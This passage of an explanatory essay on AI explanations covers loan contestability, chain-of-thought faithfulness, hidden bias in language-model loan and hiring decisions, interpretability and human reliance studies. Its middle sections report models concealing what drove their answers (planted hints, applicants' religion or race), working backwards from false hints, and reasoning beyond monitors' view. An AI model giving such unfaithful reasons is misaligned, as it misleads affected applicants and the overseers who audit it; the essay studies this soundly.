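Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. One is incorrect feature values, and the wrongly recorded missed payment is the clearest case. The applicant proves the error, and with the correct entry the model approves the loan. Because this argument assumes that the model is right, a bank that wants to resist it would have to question the model it relies on for every other customer.

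To make this argument, the applicant needs to see the file and know how the correction would change the score. The correction doesn't always help. With a debt of 12 and no missed payment, the score would be 56 − 12 = 44, which is still a refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have "what-if" access, which would let them enter a limited number of alternative values and see the model's output.

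A counterfactual could have helped with some of this. "Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan" would tell an applicant who never missed a payment what to dispute. Wachter and colleagues had this use in mind, because a person may otherwise have to check tens of thousands of items on file. The verdict that counterfactuals show only that there is an error somewhere nearby applies to people who combine them with general rules of thumb. A person who combines one with knowledge of their own life can do much better, if the counterfactual happens to involve the incorrect record. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio was recorded wrongly. Nobody can predict where a clerical error will be, so no procedure for choosing counterfactuals will reliably point to it. Huang and Grote recommend asking applicants to confirm their records,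 which is cheaper and catches every error the applicant can recognise.

Predictive multiplicity, or disagreement between equally accurate models, is a second kind of evidence. Suppose the bank trains its model ten times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting numbers, and four of the resulting models approve our applicant while six refuse. If the applicant's true features warrant a refusal, four models are wrong, and if they warrant approval, six are. Either way, one of these models picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this person. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares, those approving and those refusing.

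Disagreement among the models is a strong reason to review the case but a weaker reason to reverse the decision. The share of models in the minority can never exceed 50%, so disagreement alone cannot show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. It does show that the bank was too confident in its decision. The bank must also sample the models fairly, without regard to the applicant, or it could pick ten that happen to agree.

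Finally, an applicant may have overruling evidence, facts that the model never considered. Suppose the missed payment is real, but a computer failure at the applicant's old bank caused it, and a letter from that bank confirms this. The loan formula has no field for the reason, so the score of 40 is correct for the data it uses. A human loan officer would take the letter into account. Freiesleben and colleagues cite the principle of total evidence, stated by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1947, that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They also offer a proof that giving an ideal model more features does not increase the number of mistakes it makes on average.

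The proof seems to need a threshold of 50%. Suppose a bank lends only above 90%, and everyone in some group has a 91% chance of repaying. The bank approves them all and is wrong in 9% of cases. New evidence then splits the group into halves with chances of 89% and 93%. The bank now refuses the first half, and is wrong in 89% of those cases. It makes far more mistakes overall, but avoids some defaults, which it evidently considers much worse than refusing people who would have repaid. More evidence still serves the bank's aims, but it doesn't always lead to fewer wrong decisions.

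Overruling evidence is also hard to use in practice. No model includes the letter, so nobody can compute how it affects the chance of repayment. The outcome depends instead on the applicant negotiating with someone at the bank who is willing to listen.

### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote reach similar conclusions using a different method. They ask whether a counterfactual would give the person affected grounds for a complaint in each of several kinds of faulty decision.

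Counterfactuals are most helpful for contesting a decision when the claim is discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after scoring badly on personality tests, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. He needed to show that he would have got an interview with a better score, but also that his illness caused the low score and had no bearing on the work. Where the feature is plainly forbidden, such as race, the counterfactual alone may be enough. But a model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept her if both were. Checking for this means testing combinations of changes, and their number grows exponentially with the number of features. Three yes-or-no features have 7 combinations, and 10 have 1,023.

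Counterfactuals do worse when a generally reliable model doesn't fit one person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. This makes sense for most people because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case leaves him with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. Freiesleben and colleagues call evidence like his diagnosis "overruling". The counterfactual helps him only if he is given that particular one and knows enough medicine to see what is wrong with it.

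Huang and Grote propose letting people ask their own questions. Our applicant could query the model a limited number of times, for example to find out whether the loan would have been approved without the missed payment or with a different postcode. This makes explanation hacking harder because the bank no longer selects the counterfactual, and it lets people use what they know about themselves. Many people won't know what to ask, just as a patient with a headache may not think to mention a new pillow. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes to help by asking the right questions, as a doctor would.

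Query access could reveal trade secrets. If the bank returned exact scores, someone who knew the general form of our loan formula could recover its four unknowns (the baseline and the weights for income, debt and the interaction) from four well-chosen queries. Returning only "approve" or "refuse" reveals less, but seven such answers are still enough to locate the income our applicant needs to within 0.1, if it lies in a range of 10. Real models have many more features, so a handful of queries from each person reveals little unless many people pool their answers. Queries can also leak information about the people in the training data, and the known protections against this work only if the number of queries is limited. A tight limit protects the bank and its customers but gives the applicant fewer chances to find the error.

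The risk of gaming is a more serious objection to giving advice on recourse than to letting people contest decisions. An applicant who proves that a payment arrived on time has not gamed anything, but one who uses the same queries to find out which accounts to open has. Huang and Grote add that well-off people are better placed to exploit such knowledge, so openness could widen inequalities. Wachter and colleagues think that disclosing a limited number of counterfactuals is less open to gaming than full disclosure. This is plausible, but the best defence is a model whose features are hard to fake, which a bank would also have less reason to hide.

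The expense depends on what the bank offers. Confirming an applicant's record costs little. Answering queries about old decisions requires keeping a copy of every model the bank has used. Reporting multiplicity requires training many models and checking that each meets the same standards of fairness. The bank must also pay case workers and people who read letters about computer failures. Freiesleben and colleagues question whether a decision maker should automate its decisions if it cannot afford to support people who contest them. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable, but they warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap substitute for this support. An hour of a case worker's time costs little compared with what is at stake in a mortgage, but for a small consumer loan it could cost more than the bank expects to earn, and the bank might prefer to approve the loan or stop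 offering it.

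## Explanations from language models

A bank that finds case workers too expensive may use a language model instead, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The model could read our applicant's file, make the decision and write the letter: "We refused the loan because your debt is high for your income and you have missed a payment." Most applicants would probably find this clearer than three attributions. But the model could just as easily write a fluent letter approving the loan on the grounds that a debt of 8 is modest for someone who earns 36, so a well-written reason is no evidence that the reason caused the decision.

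LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches are imperfect, but they use known procedures to calculate explanations from a model's outputs, whereas a language model's explanation of itself is another output of the black box.

### Where the reason comes from

People can get a reason for a language model's output in three ways:

- Explanation after the answer: the model decides, and somebody then asks it why. This text cannot have influenced the decision, because the decision came first.
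- Chain of thought: the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Every word it writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so the reasoning can influence the answer, but it doesn't have to.
- Account from internals: researchers examine or alter the numbers inside the network while it produces the output. They don't rely on what the model writes about itself.

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can contradict how it actually did so, even on easy tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what researchers found when they traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solved sums such as 36 + 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, while other parts calculated. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding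 digit by digit and carrying the one. That method correctly gives 95, but the model's explanation left out the lookup table.

A chain of thought is more likely to be the real reason for an answer than an explanation given afterwards, because it comes before the answer. *CASE* (2026) describes the ideal as a causal chain in which the question affects the reasoning and only the reasoning affects the answer. If the question also affects the answer directly, through some shortcut in the network, sensible reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Researchers who study language models usually call the match between the stated reasoning and what produced the answer "faithfulness", which is much the same as fidelity.

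The bank may not have the chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and several Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary can introduce its own errors, and the customer has no original to check it against.

### Planting a hint

To test a chain of thought, researchers can change something in the prompt that should not affect the answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the change. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by reordering the options in the prompt's example multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always, say, B. The models then often chose B when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers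 but never mentioned the order of the options.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used a more direct version, adding a hint such as "the answer is C". As *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the design, they tested two models with six types of hint on questions from two standard exam-style tests. The measure was roughly

share of hints disclosed = answers that the hint changed and whose reasoning mentions it / all answers that the hint changed

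Suppose a model answers 200 questions with and without a hint, and 80 answers switch to the hinted option. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of those 80 cases, the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 120 questions don't count, because reasoning that didn't use the hint can be accurate without mentioning it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports less than 20% for the same experiments, probably because the rate varied with the type of hint. In a study by Chua and Evans that used only one type of hint, a user suggesting an answer, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which is not specially trained for reasoning, only 7%. Training for reasoning evidently helps, but no single percentage describes how faithful a model is.

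In one case, researchers also examined a model's internal computations. They gave the model a trigonometry problem with a false hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out at 0.8, which led to 4. The researchers found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 to produce 4.

Other tests alter the reasoning instead of the question. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, it still answered 12, so the step had little effect. Such tests are hard to interpret because a network often has several routes to the same answer, and when one is blocked another can take over. If the answer does change, it may be because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write. Sometimes the text shows, without any experiment, that some of the work must have happened outside it. For example, a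 model may calculate the long side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later use the correct value, 13, without comment.

Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful chains of thought are. They can understate it too, since a model that mentions every hint may leave out other causes of its answer. Still, the results are bad enough that nobody should treat a chain of thought as a record of the computation without checking it. Of 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025, 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text was faithful. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 did.

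### Loans and job applications

A loan decision can be improperly influenced by information that belongs in the file, unlike an exam answer influenced by a planted hint. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, university admissions and loans. Two of the loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and refused the other. Neither chain of thought cited religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which the model treated as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved it.

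The researchers found such cases with an automated procedure:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests facts that might influence a decision, such as the applicant's sex or how formally the application is written.
2. For each fact, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that strengthens the fact and one that weakens or removes it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and the program counts the applications where the two decisions differ.
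4. Another model reads the reasoning in those cases. If more than 30% of it cites the fact as a reason, the program drops the fact, because the reasoning discloses it.
5. A statistical test checks whether the differences go in one direction more often than chance would explain.

The last step uses McNemar's test. If b applicants get the loan only in the first version and c only in the second, the statistic is

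(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, 60 get the loan only with a formal application and 25 only with an informal one. Formal writing then raises the approval rate by 3.5 percentage points, and the statistic is 35² / 85 ≈ 14.4. Chance alone would produce a value this large about 1.5 times in 10,000. Because the program tests many facts, each one requires stronger evidence. With 100 facts, the limit is 5 times in 10,000, so this result would be statistically significant.

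Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women by roughly 2 to 3 points without citing sex as a reason. Two models favoured formal writing and good English by 3 to 5 points. Preferences for formal writing and good English need not be unfair. The procedure only shows that they affect the decision and that the reasoning omits them.

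To test the procedure, the researchers gave one model secret instructions to favour certain applicants. It found 34 of 40 such biases and raised no false alarms in another 40 cases where the model stated its bias openly. The procedure can still miss any influence that nobody suggests in step 1, and the rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended fact. The loan applications were artificial, and the models date from 2025.

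Grok 4.1 Fast behaved differently from the other models. In one test of race, 67.5% of its responses mentioned the fact, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it tended to call such facts "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The procedure counts a denial as disclosure, which makes Grok look better than it should. If race did change a decision, saying it was irrelevant is a worse explanation than not mentioning it.

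Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the same pattern in hiring. They took real résumés, changed the signs of race and sex, and added details such as a company's description of its culture. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet offered interviews to Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often than to white and male ones. Its decision changed for 63 résumés, and it did not acknowledge race or sex in any of the 63 chains of thought. In another setting, three models showed a racial bias of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable bias when they reasoned first. But bias returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

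An effect of 3.7 points means that the sentence about religion did not change the decision for most applicants. For them, the stated reason may be close enough to the truth. The applicants whose decision it did change get the same kind of letter, so they can't tell that it affected them.

Barez and colleagues don't think this standard is too strict, even though human loan officers rationalise too, partly because people can cross-examine a human expert against other evidence and partly because researchers can inspect a network's internals. The bank can also remove one sentence from a file and run the model afresh, a thousand times if needed, whereas an officer would remember the original file. *Position* (2026) describes a test of this sort that begins with the stated reason. If the model's explanation gives our applicant's missed payment as the decisive reason, the bank removes the missed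 payment and runs the model again. A second refusal shows that the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. An approval supports the reason, but doesn't rule out that changing the applicant's religion would also have changed the decision.

### Why written reasoning improves accuracy

Developers adopted chains of thought mainly because they improve answers. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word it writes, and information cannot return to an earlier layer. A long calculation may need more consecutive steps than there are layers. Writing an intermediate result makes it available to the first layer again, so the text serves as working memory, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains. To find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12, a model can write that the third side is 13, then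 add that to the other two sides to get 30.

The best argument for trusting a chain of thought is that if a problem is too hard to solve without the text, at least some of the real computation must be in it. On an easy problem, the model can do without the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tested this by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they affected what followed, and concluded that the difficulty of the task affects how much the text matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

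When writing out reasoning makes a model more accurate, part of the gain may come from the extra computation before the answer rather than from the meaning of the words. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they could first write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. In other experiments they cite, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning.

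Our applicant's file contains three facts, and a modern model can surely weigh them without writing out its reasoning. Karvonen and Marks suspect that screening résumés is similar, because a model can easily produce a plausible justification for either decision. If so, we can infer little about loan decisions from evidence that written reasoning is faithful on hard mathematics, and the text is least reliable on the kind of task where people most need a true reason.

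As models improve, more tasks become easy in this sense. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that models reason better without writing anything down when the base model, before any further training, predicts text better. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with text prediction. The UK AI Security Institute describes the same trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports from its tests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models.

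Like attributions, a model's written reasoning is still useful to developers even if it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that reading it can reveal far more misbehaviour than looking at actions and outputs alone.

### Training for reasoning that people can check

Developers can also train models to write better explanations. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that carries more information about their output. The reasoning became more consistent with the output and more relevant to the final answer. But text can predict an output without causing it, just as the reminder letters predicted the loan score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of test: altering the reasoning text to see whether the answer changes, and making the model unlearn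 the knowledge behind a reasoning step. Training a model to do well on one kind of test only partly improved its results on the other.

Some research aims instead for reasoning that people can check, whether or not it describes the model's computation. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested a way to do this on school mathematics, having found that training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to follow. They trained a large model, the prover, against a small one, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. In its helpful role, the prover wrote correct solutions that the verifier would accept. In its other role, it wrote wrong solutions meant to fool the verifier. People with limited time became better at checking the helpful solutions. However, the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss the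 team called a legibility tax.

For a mathematics problem, a checkable solution may be all anyone needs, since the validity of a proof does not depend on how the model found it. Similarly, a doctor might benefit from a sound textbook argument for a diagnosis even if the model reached it by matching similar cases. But nobody can check a loan refusal against a right answer. If the model refused the loan because of the applicant's religion, an argument about debt does not justify the refusal, even if it would satisfy any loan officer.

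### What the internals show

Explanations based on a model's internals avoid this problem by looking for causes in the network itself. One method produces an attribution graph, which shows how parts of the computation influenced one another and the output for a single prompt. The graphs for 36 + 59 and for the false trigonometry hint are examples. To draw one, researchers describe the network's activity using features that people can often recognise, such as "a number near 60". They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others.

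For our applicant, such a graph might show that features for debt and for religion both pushed towards a refusal. That would be much better evidence than the letter. But Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that these graphs don't fully explain attention, the mechanism by which a model selects which earlier words to use. The bank might see that the sentence about religion mattered without learning why the model used it. The graph also covers only one prompt, so the next applicant needs a new one. As a post-hoc explanation, it may also partly reflect the features the researchers chose. Barez and colleagues add that current tools need a lot of computing power, don't scale to the most advanced models, and produce results that even experts find hard to interpret.

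Karvonen and Marks used a simpler method that tests for one suspected cause. At each layer, the network represents a text as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers compared the average lists for texts about Black and white people and found the direction, u, that separates the two groups. They did the same for men and women. Then they changed the numbers while the model was reading a résumé:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

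Here v·u is how far the list lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose the groups average 6 and 2, so b is 4. A candidate at 5.5 moves down by 1.5, and a candidate at 2.5 moves up by 1.5. Every candidate ends up at 4, so the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish candidates.

The edit reduced bias to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the résumé gave no name and only mentioned a college with mostly Black or mostly white students, which suggests that the direction captures something more general than names. The cost in accuracy varied. These are the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

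| Model | Points lost | Score with the edit | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 69.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 76.2% | 77.3% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.2% | 75.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.8% | 79.9% |

The same edit can help explain a single decision. If the model rejects a candidate with the edit and accepts the same candidate without it, its internal representation of race or sex probably made the difference. But this tests only the factor someone thought to check, so it doesn't fully explain the decision. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

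### Networks with few connections

Rudin would advise building a language model that people can read in the first place. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with small models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each part of the network had few connections to the rest. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed parts of the network until they had the smallest circuit that could still do the task.

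These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, with only 12 parts and 9 connections, determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One part detects an opening quotation mark and another registers which type it is. A later layer then copies the type from the position of the detected mark. Removing only this circuit badly damaged performance, so the model did depend on it.

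Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It calculates the average number of opening brackets per word or symbol so far and compares this with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, a nested list with two opening brackets among 10 symbols has an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes it with two brackets. If the same two brackets are among 40 symbols, the average is only 0.05, and the model would be expected to wrongly close the list with one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure on long lists from the circuit and then confirmed it. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Few explanations pass a test as demanding as predicting an error before anyone has observed it.

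A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of equal ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the model easier to read but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Interpretable models for tabular loan data often lose a point or two of accuracy, but nobody has a readable language model that could assess a loan application.

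Later work has made the sparse models easier to read without removing this obstacle. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changing a readable part of the sparse model would change the ordinary model too. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark type, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. They hope to apply this to a few important behaviours instead of a whole model. Even then, they expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large and accept that some of what capable models do may have no simple description.

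## What explanations do for understanding, reliance and trust

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help the person who reads it. Only experiments on people can show whether it helps, and developers often skip them. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies reporting that most work in the field relies on researchers' intuition about what makes an explanation good. In the experiments that do exist, explanations tend to make people feel better informed and more willing to accept an output, but often don't help them notice when it is wrong.

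### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. A loan officer trusts the bank's model if they expect its scores to be right. Trustworthiness is a property of the model and the bank that runs it, and depends partly on whether the scores are right and whether the bank uses them fairly. Reliance is what the officer does with a score. An officer may distrust the model but follow it anyway, perhaps because a manager counts each officer's overrides.

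Researchers distinguish two kinds of bad reliance:

- overreliance = wrong outputs that people accept / all wrong outputs
- underreliance = correct outputs that people reject / all correct outputs

Suppose the model is wrong about 8 of 50 applicants, and the officer accepts 6 of the 8 wrong outputs and rejects 2 of the 42 correct ones. Overreliance is then 75% and underreliance about 5%. More trust alone would probably raise overreliance and lower underreliance, whereas a good explanation should lower both.

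Three well-known frameworks for trustworthy AI include explanation among their requirements, but none treats it as sufficient. In its 2019 AI principles, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, called for plain information about the factors or logic behind an output, so that the people affected can understand it and challenge it if it harms them. The current version adds the condition that providing this information be "feasible and useful".

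An expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines in the same year. The guidelines made "explicability" one of four ethical principles and put explainability under transparency, one of seven practical requirements. Where nobody can explain a black box, the group accepts other measures, such as audits and records that let people trace a decision. It expects more explanation when a mistake would be more serious.

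NIST's 2023 AI risk management framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. "Explainable and interpretable" is one of them, but the framework treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the others. Explaining a model that is often wrong doesn't make it trustworthy, although a good explanation might reveal the problem.

### Measuring understanding

The simplest test of understanding is to ask people what the model will do. Someone who has read the loan formula should predict a score of 50 + 10 − 12 = 48 for an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 6 and a missed payment. A person who forgets to double the debt will predict 54, which is 6 points too high.

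Noticing that the model is wrong is harder than predicting its scores. A person could predict every score perfectly and still accept the absurdly high one that the formula gives to somebody who earns 400. The most demanding test is whether people's own final decisions improve, which also matters most to a bank that pays loan officers to use the model.

Many studies measure whether people feel informed, satisfied or confident. These ratings are easy to collect and have some value, since people may refuse to use a system that makes them feel excluded. But a false explanation can make someone feel just as well informed as a true one.

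The ratings also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from models that used only well-understood features with explanations from models that used the most informative ones. People who saw both kinds side by side chose the explanations with well-understood features significantly more often than chance. Other participants rated each explanation separately. They also scored those explanations higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither procedure tested whether the explanations helped people predict the model's behaviour better or catch mistakes.

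### Clear models and missed mistakes

In the influential paper *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In the first experiment, 1,250 participants predicted the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Most had help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some could see the weights, while for others the model was a black box. Another group had no model. The different versions gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour among people who had a model had to come from how the researchers presented it.

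Seeing the weights of the two-feature model made people better at guessing its predictions. They also rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-feature black box rated theirs. However, they didn't follow the model any more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own predictions more accurate.

The researchers included the last two apartments to see whether people would correct a model's mistake. The models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they priced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1.5 million. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this figure than people with a black box did, although the researchers had expected them to be better at correcting it. Those who saw the clear two-feature model put the price at $1.48 million on average. The researchers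 had invented this apartment, so it had no true price. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with any model priced it less accurately than people without one, and people with a clear model did worst.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the effect in three of four experiments, which had 3,800 participants in total. It disappeared in the third, where people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, and in the part of the fourth where a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Their best explanation is that reading the model's weights distracts people from the apartment. A bank could cheaply do both, by asking loan officers for their own view first and by flagging applicants who are unlike its past borrowers.

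These results complicate the case for interpretable models but don't refute it. The doctors who spotted the asthma rule were examining a model before anyone used it, and they had the time and knowledge to question each part. The participants in the apartment study were laypeople pricing one apartment after another. Interpretability seems to help much more with inspecting a model before use than with making a series of estimates with it.

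### People and machines together

A bank that uses both a model and a loan officer presumably hopes that the two together will decide better than either would alone. Researchers call this complementary performance. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined earlier studies that credited explanations with improving people's decisions and found no clear case of complementary performance. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so involving people made the decisions less accurate.

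Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. A large bonus required more than 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

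When people saw the AI's answer and a figure for its confidence, they judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, better than people or the AI did alone. When LIME also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, they scored 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. Replacing LIME's highlights with ones a researcher had chosen by hand didn't help on the reviews, so poor fidelity was probably not the main problem.

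The average hides two effects that cancel out. A team's accuracy is

(share of advice that is correct × accuracy when it is correct) + (share that is wrong × accuracy when it is wrong)

Suppose the AI is right 84% of the time, and people accept 96% of its correct answers and correct 52% of its mistakes. The team's accuracy is 0.84 × 0.96 + 0.16 × 0.52, or about 89%. Now suppose an explanation makes the AI more persuasive, so that people accept 98% of its correct answers but correct only 42% of its mistakes. The team's accuracy is then 0.84 × 0.98 + 0.16 × 0.42, which is still about 89%. These figures are invented, but Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern for the beer reviews and the law questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

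Accepting a model's wrong prediction and overriding a correct one may not matter equally to a bank. If a loan officer's main job is to catch the model's mistakes, an explanation that halves the number of mistakes caught makes the officer less useful, even if average accuracy stays the same.

The participants' opinions would not have revealed these results. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the most elaborate handmade explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

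### People who judge a decision about themselves

Most experiments study people who use a model to do a task. Decision subjects are in a different position, because they see one decision, know their own circumstances and want to know whether to object. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders, ran a large experiment on this. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine themselves as each of five credit applicants and to accept or challenge the decision. Two of the decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals:

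- The lender had the wrong data. Its records showed a debt collection account that the applicant never had.
- The algorithm relied too heavily on one feature. It refused someone with an income of £180,000 because of debt collection accounts alone.
- The algorithm ignored a relevant feature, an income of £280,000.

Participants earned money for correct answers and saw one of four kinds of explanation. The baseline listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the average for past applicants. The second showed only the features that the algorithm used, with the importance and direction of each, much like a feature attribution. The third combined parts of both, and the fourth added the exact rule. The table gives the baseline result, then the difference from it for each of the other explanations, in percentage points.

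| | Baseline: all the data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Identified the most important feature | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
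| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about the algorithm's logic felt more able to challenge its errors but were worse at doing so. In one sense they did understand it better, since more of them could name its most important feature. Belton and colleagues suspect that once people have seen the rule, they check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the rule is sensible. If our applicant received a letter with the full loan formula, she might likewise confirm that 50 + 6 − 16 is 40 without asking why one late payment should double a debt.

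Every group in the experiment saw some explanation, so it can't show whether explaining is better than saying nothing. The researchers used their own simplified model of who falls behind on payments to decide which refusals were wrong, and a real lender might have defended some of those refusals. The participants were judging strangers' files, while real applicants know their own affairs and have more reason to look closely. Even so, the experiment is better evidence about refused applicants than the evidence from beer reviews. It supports giving refused applicants their data, which Huang and Grote recommend for other reasons.

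*Project ExplAIn* (2019) found that the importance and purpose of explanations depend on the context. For this study, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) and its national institute for data science (The Alan Turing Institute) consulted the public and industry.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

By 2026, a systematic review had covered 107 experiments on how people respond to AI explanations. The earliest dates from 2001, but most appeared after 2018. Most of the experiments that measured acceptance of the AI's advice found that explanations increased it. Many also found an increase in trust, though some found no effect and a few found a decrease. Results on the quality of people's decisions conflict. Some teams reported improvements, while others said explanations caused information overload or confirmed what people already believed. Few researchers measured whether people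 caught errors. Many used mock-ups instead of working AI systems, which makes the experiments easier to control but leaves it unclear how people would behave with a real system.

The results from the apartment and beer review studies do not hold everywhere. In 2023, Lee and Chew found that counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance among both experts and laypeople. In 2025, Weller and colleagues linked explanations of why a model gave its output to people correctly overruling it more often. That same year, Brito Duarte and colleagues compared individuals with groups and found that people tended to rely too much on AI when they had no explanations.

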